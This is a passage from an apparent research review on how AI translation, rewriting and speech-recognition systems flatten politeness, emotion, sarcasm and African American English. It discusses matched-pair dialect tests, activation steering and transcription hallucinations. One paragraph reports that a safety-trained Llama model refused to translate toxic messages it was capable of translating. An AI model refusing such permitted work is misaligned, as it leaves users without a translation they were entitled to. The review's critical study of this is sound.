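The first-name problem differs from flattening because it makes a polite message less polite than the writer intended. Tenzer and colleagues looked for this effect in five emails that American employees of a technology company wrote for the experiment. In each, a subordinate writes to a supervisor to ask for more time, decline an invitation, disagree, apologise or say thank you. GPT-4.5 translated the emails into Japanese under three prompts. The first contained only a request for a translation, the second added that the reader was a Japanese supervisor, and the third also included an explanation of Japanese business etiquette.

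Under the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 used polite grammar correctly but got some social conventions wrong. It dropped "I", which Japanese writers usually leave out, and used honorific verb forms. But it still addressed the supervisor by first name, adding only the polite suffix *-san* or *-sama*, and in some emails thanked the supervisor in advance for agreeing. When the prompt described the reader, GPT-4.5 switched to surnames and stopped thanking them in advance.

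Tenzer and colleagues expected the plain translations to be too direct, and the more detailed prompts to fix this. But when they coded how bluntly each email states its main point, they found little difference between the prompts, perhaps because five emails contain only a handful of such statements. Fifty native speakers also rated how appropriate the politeness, directness and formality were on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the plain translations 5.52, those for a Japanese supervisor 5.72 and those with the etiquette lesson 5.83. So the plain translations were too familiar by Japanese standards, and possibly too direct, but most readers would probably have accepted them.

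The etiquette prompt created a problem that the raters couldn't detect because they didn't see the English. In one email, an employee asks for two more days because a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The Japanese version attributes part of the trouble to "my failure to check properly". Japanese readers may well treat this as a polite formula, but the employee never said she had failed to check anything. Somebody who later consults the email to find out why the report was late could conclude that she admitted to a mistake she didn't make.

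### What newer models do

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested more recent ones, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 5,624 lines of film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each line, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 16 yes-or-no questions and then judged the translations by them. Some questions concern the meaning, others the tone and intent, and others the social fit, such as whether a Korean speaker uses the right honorifics for the listener. The shares of questions that translations passed, averaged over ten systems, are:

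| Questions about | Into Arabic | Into Bengali | Into Indonesian | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 69.9% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Tone and intent | 56.8% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Social fit | 51.4% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 55.6% |

Every system did worse on tone than on meaning, and worse still on social fit. The averages include some weak systems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90% of all questions. Checks with other judges showed no sign that it favoured its own translations. The common weaknesses were casual speech in Arabic and, in Korean, figurative phrases and verb endings that mark emotion.

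The drop from meaning to social fit is probably smaller than it appears in the table. When native speakers answered a sample of the same questions, they were more lenient than Gemini. Haznitrama and Oh estimate that pass rates would have been 12 to 19 percentage points higher with human judges in every language except Arabic, with the larger corrections on tone and social fit. But the native speakers saw only the translation, so they could not tell when a warm remark had become a cold one.

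In one Indonesian example, the speaker gently tells a woman called Zhiya that nobody can change the past. Google Translate's Korean version is accurate, and CometKiwi ranked it in the top quarter, but it is so stiff that it passed only 2 of 23 questions. Even among Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations, 10% to 12% of those that quality metrics ranked in the top quarter failed at least 40% of the questions. Quality metrics therefore still miss such failures in translations by newer models, as Havaldar and colleagues found with older metrics and models.

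Instructions made a large difference on about 1,090 difficult lines. Seven models passed 36% of the questions when told to translate literally, and 51% when told about the situation, the purpose and the differences between the two cultures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 40% and 75%. The literal prompt forbade models to adapt tone or register, so the lower scores show what is lost in a literal translation rather than how models translate by default.

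Haznitrama and Oh also ran six-turn conversations, and the stronger models' translations got no worse as the conversation went on. In the chains of rewrites, by contrast, texts drifted further with each step. Each turn of a conversation starts from something a speaker has just said, so errors have less chance to build up.

### Telling the model who is speaking to whom

Describing the situation seems to be the most useful instruction. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had models translate English sentences into five languages, with or without a short brief about the audience, tone and purpose. A model judge rated how well each translation suited the brief, from 0 to 100. The brief raised this rating by about 10 points on average for the three larger Gemma models. For one of them, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the rating rose by 16.5 points for conversation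 and 14.8 for social media comments, but only 2.5 for how-to articles.

One reason for this pattern is that models default to written, fairly formal language, which suits a how-to article but makes a text to a friend sound stiff. But the gain doesn't prove that the translations made without the brief had lost anything, because the judge always knew the brief and the model had to guess. A human translator who saw only "I am glad that you agree" would not know that the sender was being sarcastic to a friend.

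Most of the benefit came from facts about the context, such as "this is a conversation between friends", rather than from instructions such as "use an informal tone". This may help explain why the instruction "keep the original sentiment" had so little effect in other experiments. Such an instruction gives the model no new information, whereas a description of the situation indicates which of several possible tones the speaker meant.

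Users rarely write briefs, but a model can write its own. Merx and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the surrounding paragraph and asked it to describe the setting, audience and tone before translating. This achieved 80% of the gain from briefs that people had checked, while only including the paragraph in the prompt helped much less. Standard metrics again failed to reflect the improvement, with scores falling in all five languages when the model had a brief.

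### Emotion in translated novels

Politeness scorers aren't much use for fiction, where an insult or a cry of grief may be what the author wants. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared seven Italian versions of 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. Three were by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model, three were those same translations edited by professional translators, and one was the published human translation.

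They counted words that appear in an Italian emotion lexicon. The human translation had 738, the GPT models 717 and 718, and Mistral 636. Editing raised all three machine versions to between 728 and 745. The versions differ in length, so these counts alone don't show that the models lost emotion and the editors restored it. Emotion words make up 33.3% of the words counted in the human translation, 33.0% for GPT-3.5, 32.7% for GPT-4 and 31.4% for Mistral. The GPT models' shares are almost the same as the human translator's, and editing changed them by less than half a percentage point.

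Castaldo and colleagues put more weight on emotional peaks. They picked the 20 sentences with the most intense vocabulary in the human translation and counted how many were about as intense in each of the other versions. The machine translations matched 5 or 6 of them. After editing, GPT-3.5's version matched 8, GPT-4's 7 and Mistral's only 4. The percentages beside these counts in the paper fit a total of 13 sentences, not 20, so the true rates are uncertain. The researchers suggest that Mistral's editors were too busy correcting mistakes to attend to emotion. This is plausible, but a difference of two sentences could easily be due to chance.

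Regression to the mean is a bigger problem for this result. The 20 sentences are the ones in which this translator happened to choose the strongest words, so any other version will tend to look milder, including one by an equally good human translator. A second human translation would show how much milder. Castaldo and colleagues also didn't score Atwood's English, so the results show how far the models depart from one Italian translation, but not how far the models or the translator depart from the original.

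The second experiment compared translations with their sources. Two small systems, TowerPlus-2B and NLLB-600M, translated a million tokens of Italian science fiction into English, and the English had more emotion words than the Italian. Much of this increase may come from the lexicon used to count those words. It was built for English and later adapted to other languages, so it probably covers English emotion words better. TowerPlus, a language model, used more words associated with trust, surprise and anticipation than NLLB, a conventional translation system. These differences were modest and largest in emotional passages. The lexicon's bias can't explain them, since both systems wrote English.

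### Swearing, insults and sarcasm

Softening should be easiest to find in translations of swearing, but human translators soften swearing too. *Subtitling strategies of swear words in the stand up comedy Mo Amer* (2025) covers 174 English swear words in a comedy special with Arabic subtitles. The subtitlers translated none of them with an Arabic taboo word. They most often chose a euphemism (44%), and otherwise used a neutral word or left the swearing out. According to *Translating vulgar language in video game localization* (2025), the official English version of the Chinese game *Black Myth: Wukong* also made the vulgar language less offensive overall. A model that tones down swearing may be doing what a professional would do for the same audience. That is a reasonable standard for entertainment, but a court or a complaints office needs to know what the person said.

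Some evidence suggests that machines soften language in the same way. *Veed.AI Arabic subtitling of English taboo expressions*, a study of automatic subtitles for *The Wolf of Wall Street*, reports that the tool usually understates or omits sexual and scatological language. Omission makes the speaker sound more polite and also loses the emphasis that swearing can add.

Language models can also fail by refusing to translate. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that a Llama 3.1 model with safety training refused to translate some toxic messages. After further training on translation, a version of the same model translated every refused message the researchers checked, so the refusals came from training rather than a lack of ability. Readers can at least see a refusal and ask someone else to translate, but they can't tell from a softened translation that the original was harsher.

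Researchers tend to design large tests of current systems in ways that miss softening. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports on the toxicity of translations in 207 languages, but its test flags a translation only if it is more toxic than the source, so a system that softened every insult would pass. Haznitrama and Oh removed scenes with profanity, insults or slurs from their data, so their results don't cover the lines in which tone is most at risk.

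There is even less evidence on sarcasm. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, a model given no brief turned the sarcastic "I am glad that you agree" into a formal French sentence of sincere approval. When the brief mentioned the sarcasm, the model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", roughly "Oh great, so you agree after all", which a friend would probably hear as sarcastic. This is only one example. *Sarcasm Detection in a Less-Resourced Language* (2024) reports that an older model sometimes dropped slang when translating sarcastic posts from English into Slovenian, while a GPT model kept whole texts intact. The study did not test whether Slovenian readers still recognised the sarcasm, as a proper experiment would need to.

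### Translated and native writing differ anyway

The alignment score compares each message with its own translation, while the evidence for flattened politeness compares translated English messages with different messages that Spanish, Japanese and Chinese speakers wrote. If English-speaking Wikipedia editors vary less in politeness than Japanese ones, a perfect translation of their messages will also vary less.

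Human translators might narrow the range too. Suppose the English messages have a spread equivalent to 0.15 on the Japanese scale, and good human translations of them have a spread of 0.12. The gap between native Japanese (0.20) and the machine translations (0.09) is 0.11. Of that, 0.05 would come from the English writers, 0.03 from the ordinary effects of translating and only 0.03 from the machine.

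Translated text has features of its own, which linguists call *translationese*. In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues asked expert translators to mark passages that were too literal to sound natural. The translators also checked the reference translations, mostly by humans, that developers use to train translation models. More than a fifth of the text was unnatural in 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones, so models may have learned some of their stiffness from human translators.

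Li and colleagues found that the share of noticeably unnatural documents fell from 43% to 25% when GPT-4 polished its translations in a second step. Asking for natural language in the translation prompt didn't reliably help. Polishing can also change the tone of a text, but they measured only how natural the result was.

Translationese may also distort the scores. Havaldar and colleagues trained their scorers on native writing, and these scorers may give unfamiliar phrasing a middling score. Their embeddings suggest that the translated phrasing is quite unfamiliar. The average polite text and the average rude text in the same language were 2.0 units apart, but polite translations were 2.7 units from polite native writing, and rude translations were 2.3 units from rude native writing.

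Even so, the English writers can't account for all of the narrowing. When GPT-4 translated the same English messages with RASTA's examples instead of the plain prompt, the spread of politeness rose from 0.14 to 0.18 in Spanish, from 0.10 to 0.13 in Japanese and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Chinese. Either GPT-4 had been leaving out differences in politeness that it could express, or the native examples led it to phrase them in ways that the scorers recognise. Asking native speakers to rate both sets of translations, without knowing which was which, could show which explanation is right. If they also rated human translations of the same messages, the results would show how much of the flattening is specific to GPT-4.

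## Matched-pair tests of dialect

A message in AAE, unlike one in Japanese, is already in English, so a model that passes it on could leave the dialect unchanged. Researchers test how models treat dialect using *matched pairs*, two texts with the same content, one in AAE and one in SAE. They give both to the same model with the same instructions. If the content really is the same, any consistent difference in the model's behaviour must come from the dialect.

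### What a rewrite can lose

Some AAE grammar has no equally short equivalent in SAE. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, give the example "he be walking to school", where the uninflected "be" marks a habit. Unlike "He is walking to school", the sentence can be true while he is asleep in bed, so an editor who treats "be" as a slip changes the meaning. If the tenant writes "The heater be cutting out" and the office reads "The heater is cutting out", it may send someone to look at one breakdown when she was reporting breakdowns all winter. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, render "He be doing too much" as "He is always doing too much", which keeps the habitual meaning but is perhaps a little stronger than the original.

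*Negative concord* lets several negative words express a single negation, as in the tenant's "ain't sent nobody". "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems", so a rewrite can keep the facts and lose only the speaker's way of talking.

### Getting the content to match

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on exam questions in Standard American English (SAE) and in African American English (AAE). A language model had converted the questions into AAE using eleven of its grammatical features. GPT-4 Turbo answered 85.3% of the social science questions correctly in SAE and 71.1% in AAE, and every model did worse on AAE in every group of subjects. The models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in AAE. The conversion may have changed the meaning of some questions,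 but probably too few to explain a 14-point drop, since converting them back gave 93.7% semantic equivalence. A model that misunderstands AAE could get both the facts and the tone wrong in a summary.

However, artificial AAE can contain more dialect features than real speakers use. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses 20 pairs of messages that express confrontation or frustration, much like the tenant's, and applies nine AAE features wherever the grammar allows. When De Timmerman and colleagues ran a classifier on 100 turns from interviews with AAE speakers, it found any of five common features in only 14. A model may therefore respond differently to a text with many AAE features than to an ordinary message.

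### An audit with real tweets

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from real AAE instead. The researchers took 17,479 tweets from a collection that uses location and social networks to infer which writers are African American. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then translated the result back into AAE, giving a triplet of the original tweet, the SAE version and the new AAE version.

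For the main test, they cut each tweet and its translation in two. They showed six open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) the first part and asked which of two endings continued it better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for instance, the choice was between "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room", and five of the six models preferred the second. Separately, they had the models label the sentiment of each version as positive, neutral or negative. These are the overall results:

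| Model | AAE ending chosen after SAE | AAE ending chosen after AAE | Pairs with different sentiment labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 63% | 15% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 40% | 19% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 29% | 43% | 21% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) 32B | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 45% | 53% |

Four of the six models chose the SAE ending more often than not even after an AAE opening. All six favoured SAE endings after AAE when the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. The models strongly favour SAE by default, but the researchers' conclusion that they fail to adapt to AAE is too strong. All except DeepSeek's model chose AAE endings more often after AAE than after SAE, and Phi-4 chose them about twice as often.

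Part of that default may be unrelated to dialect. People wrote the AAE endings on Twitter, whereas Gemini wrote the SAE ones, and language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text. One tweet contains "Would Hang Upp", where the odd capitals and spelling probably lower the probability more than the grammar does. Comparing the SAE endings with Gemini's own AAE back-translations would have separated the effect of dialect from that of machine authorship.

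The choice between endings also depends on where the researchers cut the sentence. When they cut at the midpoint, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening 60% of the time, up from 40%. They explain that the mismatched ending comes from a parallel sentence and can repeat or omit a word at the join, which leads models to reject it as ungrammatical. That is plausible, but it means the exact percentages aren't very reliable. The models' probabilities favoured SAE wherever the researchers cut the sentence.

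In all six models, the preference for SAE was strongest with negative concord and similar constructions, ahead of single markers such as habitual "be". This ranking combines the preferences after AAE and SAE openings, so it doesn't isolate what happens when the user writes AAE. Still, it suggests that "ain't sent nobody" is one of the parts of the tenant's message most likely to disappear.

### Separating dialect from mistranslation

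The sentiment labels differed between the AAE and SAE versions for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these differences could be Gemini's fault. If it translated an angry tweet as a cheerful one, a model would be right to label the two differently. The researchers therefore use a measure called conditional Dialect Group Invariance:

cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translation label)

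The measure is the share of pairs with matching labels, counting only tweets that a model labels the same before and after the round trip through SAE. This filter would probably exclude the wrongly cheerful tweet, because its back-translation would be cheerful too and its label would differ from the original's. The measure also counts only tweets whose back-translations AAE speakers judged natural, because a back-translation that has drifted into SAE is no longer a second AAE version.

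With the condition in place, labels still differed for 13% to 48% of pairs, so mistranslation explains little of the disagreement. But the condition doesn't remove inconsistency unrelated to dialect. A model that picked one of three labels at random would have a cDGI of one third and no dialect bias. Llama and DeepSeek's model may be labelling partly at random, since they gave all three versions of a tweet the same label only 28% and 30% of the time. The 13% to 21% for the other four models is a better guide to the effect of dialect, but it still needs to be compared with how often labels change between two SAE paraphrases.

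### Steering a model toward the speaker's dialect

The researchers then used *activation steering* to change the models' behaviour without retraining them. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Activation steering has three steps.

First, the researchers ran 7,000 matched openings through the model and subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE ones at each layer. The average difference is a direction that points from SAE toward AAE. Second, they looked for the layers that matter most. They scrambled the model's input at the AAE words, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and recorded how far each restoration moved the model toward the AAE ending. They kept the four layers with the largest effect. Third, while the model ran on new text, they added the direction to every activation in those layers:

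new activation = old activation + strength × layer's weight × dialect direction

The weights are larger for layers that had more effect in the second step. The researchers chose the strength on 1,000 other pairs and tested the result on 2,000 more. Averaged over the six models, the shares of endings that matched the dialect of the opening were:

| Method | After AAE | After SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 38% | 84% |
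| Prompt with an instruction | 42% | 84% |
| Prompt with four examples | 45% | 85% |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 48% | 83% |
| Steering | 60% | 83% |

Steering also reduced the share of pairs with different sentiment labels, by 4 to 14 percentage points. It barely affected scores on general knowledge and mathematics.

That instruction was a weak way to ask for AAE, though, because it told the model to treat the dialects as equivalent and judge only the meaning. In another test, the researchers asked for the "most stylistically consistent" ending, which is closer to what a user might say. That wording changed the share of AAE endings after AAE by at most 7 points, up for some models and down for others.

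Three AAE speakers from the research team also compared continuations from the steered and unsteered models for 200 openings, without knowing which model had written each. They found the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73% of their judgements and the unsteered one in 10%. They flagged the AAE as exaggerated in 35% of the unsteered continuations, compared with 5% of the steered ones. So the unsteered models didn't always fall back on SAE, but sometimes wrote exaggerated AAE instead.

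### Continuing a text and passing it on

"Silently correct" is a stronger claim than these tests support, because the models had no text to pass on and so nothing to correct. When a model rewrites or quotes someone, it can copy "ain't" from the input, whereas in the continuation test it has to favour AAE that it hasn't yet seen. A preference for SAE endings might therefore matter little when a model quotes someone, but it might matter more in a rewrite, because people usually ask for one to improve something.

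De Timmerman and colleagues came closer to a test of relaying. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini five turns of a real interview with an AAE speaker, told them who would speak next, and summarised what that person would say. The models then wrote that turn 50 times for each of 100 excerpts. At least one of the five AAE features appeared in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns and 14% of the real ones. With only 100 real turns, the true human rate could be from about 8% to 22%, so the gap may be small. The summaries were also in SAE, which may have led the models to use it more.

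Ignorance of the dialect doesn't seem to be the cause. De Timmerman and colleagues separately asked the models to detect the five features in the interviews. Gemini with reasoning switched on did best by far, with an F1 score of 0.91, yet it wrote the least AAE.

In the tweet audit, Gemini 3 Flash translated every tweet into SAE. A separate sentiment classifier labelled 19% of the originals and 25% of the translations positive. It labelled 357 tweets negative in the original and positive in translation, and 87 the reverse. Gemini may have made the tweets more positive, or the classifier may have missed happiness expressed in AAE, as GPT-4o-mini did in the study by Dorn and colleagues. Three AAE speakers checked whether the sentiment had survived in 2,000 of the tweets, and they agreed with one another on 91% of them, but that figure doesn't measure how often they thought it had survived.

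De Timmerman and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which Deas and colleagues had models convert AAE into SAE and the reverse. The models routinely failed to preserve the meaning and tone of the AAE. This is the most direct evidence of loss, but in both cases the researchers had asked for a change of dialect. None of these experiments gave a model an AAE message to proofread, summarise or quote and then counted how many dialect features survived. (In speech, recognition software and court reporters can lose the dialect before a language model receives the words.) The default toward SAE is well supported. It is a reasonable guess that this default carries over to relayed messages, and the rewriting experiments on other kinds of text make it more likely.

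### Where the default may come from

AAE is scarce in the text that models learn from, which is probably enough to produce some preference for SAE. Preference training could add to it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, the models that score outputs during this kind of training. The study took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to convert all the prompts and answers into AAE. On average, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE. All 17 also scored SAE answers above the same answers in AAE, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, even when the prompt was in AAE.

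The result was different for 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Six reward models preferred SAE, nine preferred AAE and two showed no clear preference. The large effect in the first test may therefore be partly due to clumsy text. AAE-speaking students had rated one of the two conversion tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Few people would write a chatbot's answer in AAE spelling, either. The second test is also limited, because the texts were mostly tweets and the reward models scored them without a prompt. Mire and colleagues have shown that reward models could push a model away from AAE, but it's unclear how strong this effect is when the AAE is natural.

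Models may default to writing that is American as well as standard. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss for two weeks' leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its most common suggestions included pizza for the food and Christmas for the festival. The Indians relied on the suggestions more, taking 53% of their text from GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions led the Indians to write more like Americans, and some to describe their own food and festivals as an outsider would.

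Because people were randomly assigned to write with or without suggestions, this experiment is good evidence that a model can change how people from another country write, even when they have the final say. It isn't a matched-pair test, though, because different people wrote in each condition and the content could change along with the style. For example, someone who accepts "pizza" has changed the subject but not the variety of English. The writers also approved each suggestion, so the model didn't produce the finished text on its own.

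### When a model overdoes the dialect

Telling a model to write in AAE can produce a caricature. Dunlap and McCoy had Llama 3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2 write tweets in AAE and tell life stories as African American interviewees, then compared the results with real tweets and interviews. In the tweets, Llama used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people did but habitual "be" only a tenth as often, while GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did. In the interviews, people used negative concord in 515 of every 10,000 sentences and GPT-4o-mini used it in 23.

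The figures for rare features are unreliable. Dunlap and McCoy's program for detecting habitual "be" was 99% accurate, but people used the feature in only about 30 of every 10,000 interview sentences, and a 1% error rate means about 100 errors in that many sentences. The gap in negative concord is more reliable, because if the program had often detected it where there was none, it would have found more than 23 cases in GPT-4o-mini's text.

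The models' life stories also relied on stereotypes. Narrators had absent fathers, grew up among gangs and drug dealers, and escaped through basketball or the military. GPT-4o-mini's stories were markedly more positive in tone than the real speakers' stories, with an average sentiment score of 0.26 against 0.14. The prompt named the narrator's race and asked for a life story, so the stereotypes may come from those instructions rather than from the dialect. A model that rewrites an existing text, such as one about a broken heater, has less room to invent details about the speaker's life.

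Black Americans rated such imitations more favourably. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continue real interviews and tweets after seeing a few examples of AAE. Then 228 Black Americans rated the continuations from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), without knowing which ones people had written. GPT-4o-mini's interview continuations averaged 1.01 for sounding like something a Black American would say, compared with 0.39 for the real speakers' words. On average, the raters didn't find the interview continuations mocking. Llama's tweets were the exception, scoring 0.14 for mockery compared with −0.79 for the real ones.

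The averages hide some bad cases. Mixtral had one interviewee say "ah managed tuh keep mah grades up", which a rater strongly agreed was mocking. Scoring higher than real speakers isn't necessarily better, either. The real interviews averaged 0.18 on whether the text contained AAE features, while GPT-4o-mini's continuations averaged 1.18. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some AAE speakers may find this excessive. A model relaying a real person's words should use as much AAE as she did. If it used more, it would exaggerate her dialect, however authentic the result sounded.

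### What Black Americans say they want

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a model should use in seven situations. Most wanted either SAE or an option to switch between SAE and AAE, and few wanted AAE all the time. Respondents leaned toward SAE for email completion, and were more willing to let a model detect and follow their dialect in text messages. De Timmerman and colleagues cite Finch and colleagues (2025), whose AAE-speaking raters liked chatbots less the more AAE features the chatbots used.

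Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use writing tools in Google Docs and ChatGPT. The tools failed to recognise common names and expressions, and participants found the corrections hurtful and alienating. "It wasn't built for us" was a phrase from the interviews. Yet participants also disliked a tool's attempts to write African American English (AAE), which seemed to be based on assumptions about them. Many valued the tools for making their writing more professional. The group was small, mostly under 35 and recruited partly through the lead researcher's own contacts, so the study can show that people hold these views but not how common the views are.

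A person can reasonably hold all of these preferences, wanting help with SAE when they ask for it, no correction when they don't, and no imitation of Black speech from a machine. But both studies are mainly about tools that talk to people or help them write, and neither covered how people feel when someone else's software rewrites or quotes them. The tenant might choose SAE for her own email to the office and still object if the office's software rewrote her words in SAE and presented them as a direct quotation.

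## Speech: transcripts, interpreters and translated voices

The AAE in the matched-pair tests was written, so it reached the models intact. Before a model handles speech, a program usually turns it into text, and much of a speaker's tone is in the sound. Suppose someone from the landlord's office phones the tenant on the ninth day and asks how she is coping. She says nothing for two seconds, laughs once without amusement, and answers in a low, flat voice, "I'm, uh, I'm fine." Anyone listening would know that she isn't, though the caller could have believed her if she had said "I'm fine" quickly and lightly.

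### One answer, three programs

The office's software might pass her answer through three programs, each of which receives only the output of the one before:

| Program | Possible output | What it can lose | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | "I'm fine." | Pitch, pace, the pause, "uh", the laugh, accent, dialect grammar | Words nobody said |
| Language model | "Tenant says she is fine and can wait." | Any hesitation or dialect left in the transcript | A claim or mood she didn't express |
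| Speech synthesiser | The same sentence in a bright voice | Any cue it doesn't turn into sound | A pitch, pace, accent and mood |

If the transcript leaves out the laugh, the later programs can't recover it. Every spoken sentence has some pitch and pace, so the synthesiser has to supply a tone even when the text gives no sign of the speaker's mood.

A more careful transcript, such as "(pause) [laughs] I'm, uh, I'm fine", would warn the reader. In *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026) tested how much such details reveal about intent. They trained classifiers to label what each utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, agreeing or stalling, then retrained them on transcripts without punctuation or fillers like "um" and "mhm". For RoBERTa, a standard model for such tasks, the average F1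 score fell from 0.593 to 0.485 on work meetings, from 0.449 to 0.393 on phone conversations and from 0.745 to 0.698 on call-centre dialogues.

The call-centre result is partly an artefact. People often say only "mhm" or "uh-huh" to show they are listening, so deleting those words left the classifier with nothing to label. When Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam deleted only "um", "uh" and "erm", most of the loss in the call-centre dialogues disappeared, but some remained in the meetings. When they deleted the longer list of fillers, a simple word-counting classifier found only 10% of the moments when a speaker stalls before answering, down from 31%. The tenant's "I'm, uh, I'm fine" is close to such a moment. A human reader could probably infer more from the context than these small classifiers. But the experiment measures only part of what speech loses when it is transcribed, because even the untidied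 transcripts didn't record pitch or pace.

### Hesitations that recognisers leave out

Some transcribers write down every "uh" and repeated word, producing a *verbatim* transcript, while others write only the fluent message, producing an *intended* one. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings with both kinds of transcript. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) fine-tuned copies of Whisper on different mixtures of the two. When between 15% and 85% of the examples were verbatim, the recogniser wrote some hesitations and omitted others, and users could not control which.

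They also compared several recognisers on speech with hesitations, repetitions, cut-off words and sounds such as laughter and sighs. The F1 scores, as percentages, are:

| Recogniser | English, all types | English, laughter and other sounds | German, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 12.0 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
| Canary-1B | 19.9 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | 85.8 | 68.8 | 44.5 |
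| Wagner and colleagues' model | 90.7 | 87.3 | 93.8 |

Wagner and colleagues work for the company that built the last model, and they recorded the German test themselves, so the model's lead over AssemblyAI's product needs confirming. The gap between AssemblyAI and Whisper is harder to dispute, and it shows that a current recogniser can keep most hesitations in English speech.

Whisper can detect hesitation but leaves it out by default. In one test, Wagner and colleagues left all of its existing parameters unchanged and trained only 27 new tokens, including some that specify which kind of transcript to write. This raised the English score from 12% to 53% and the German score from 10% to 79%, although the verbatim training examples were all in English. The tenant's "uh" is therefore probably recoverable from the recording.

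The usual way of scoring recognisers can reward this. Word error rate compares the output with a reference transcript:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the reference

Scoring against an intended transcript counts a correctly transcribed "uh" as an error. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 recognisers on 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stutter, using both kinds of reference. Against the intended transcripts, NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 had the lowest error rate, 13.9%, and an NVIDIA model that relies less on the preceding words came fifth with 27.4%. Against the verbatim transcripts, that second model came first with 17.2%, ahead of Canary with 22.0%. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 16.1% against the intended transcripts and 25.0% against the verbatim ones. A buyer who looks only at the first ranking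 may choose a product that leaves out more of what speakers actually said.

A speech recogniser that removes repeated words can also change the meaning. When one speaker said "you're you're you're a bully", Canary transcribed it as "you're bullied", which makes the person addressed the victim.

*AgenticASR* (2026) presents a system designed to turn speech with fillers, false starts and self-corrections into clean written text.

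 That suits someone who is dictating an email, but it would be a poor way to record an interview or a complaint.

### Words nobody said

Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, much as a language model does, so it can produce fluent text that has no basis in the recording. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found invented content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. Roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. The paper also cites an experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

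*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven speech recognisers for invented text in transcripts of real speech. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and marked any text that didn't correspond to the sound. The recognisers invented or wrongly repeated something in 21% to 44% of the clips, with Whisper large-v3 at 24%. Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

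The most common inventions included "thank you", "okay", "good" and "yeah", which can change the tone of a conversation. If the clerk tells the tenant that someone will come next week and she says nothing, an invented "okay" makes her seem to agree to the delay, and an invented "thank you" makes her sound pleased about it. Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions in recordings with long pauses, so a reluctant silence may be especially likely to be transcribed as words.

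How often newer systems invent content varies widely with the recording. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), recognisers invented content in about 0.01% of English samples from standard benchmarks, and in 0.3% to 1.8% of samples in which people switched between languages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two language models that take speech as input, and reports low rates on parliamentary speech but up to 20% on noisier phone calls. The studies tested different systems and defined inventions differently, so the figures don't show a trend. But they suggest that a system with a low rate on clean recordings may still have a high rate on noisy calls.

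### Court reporters and interpreters

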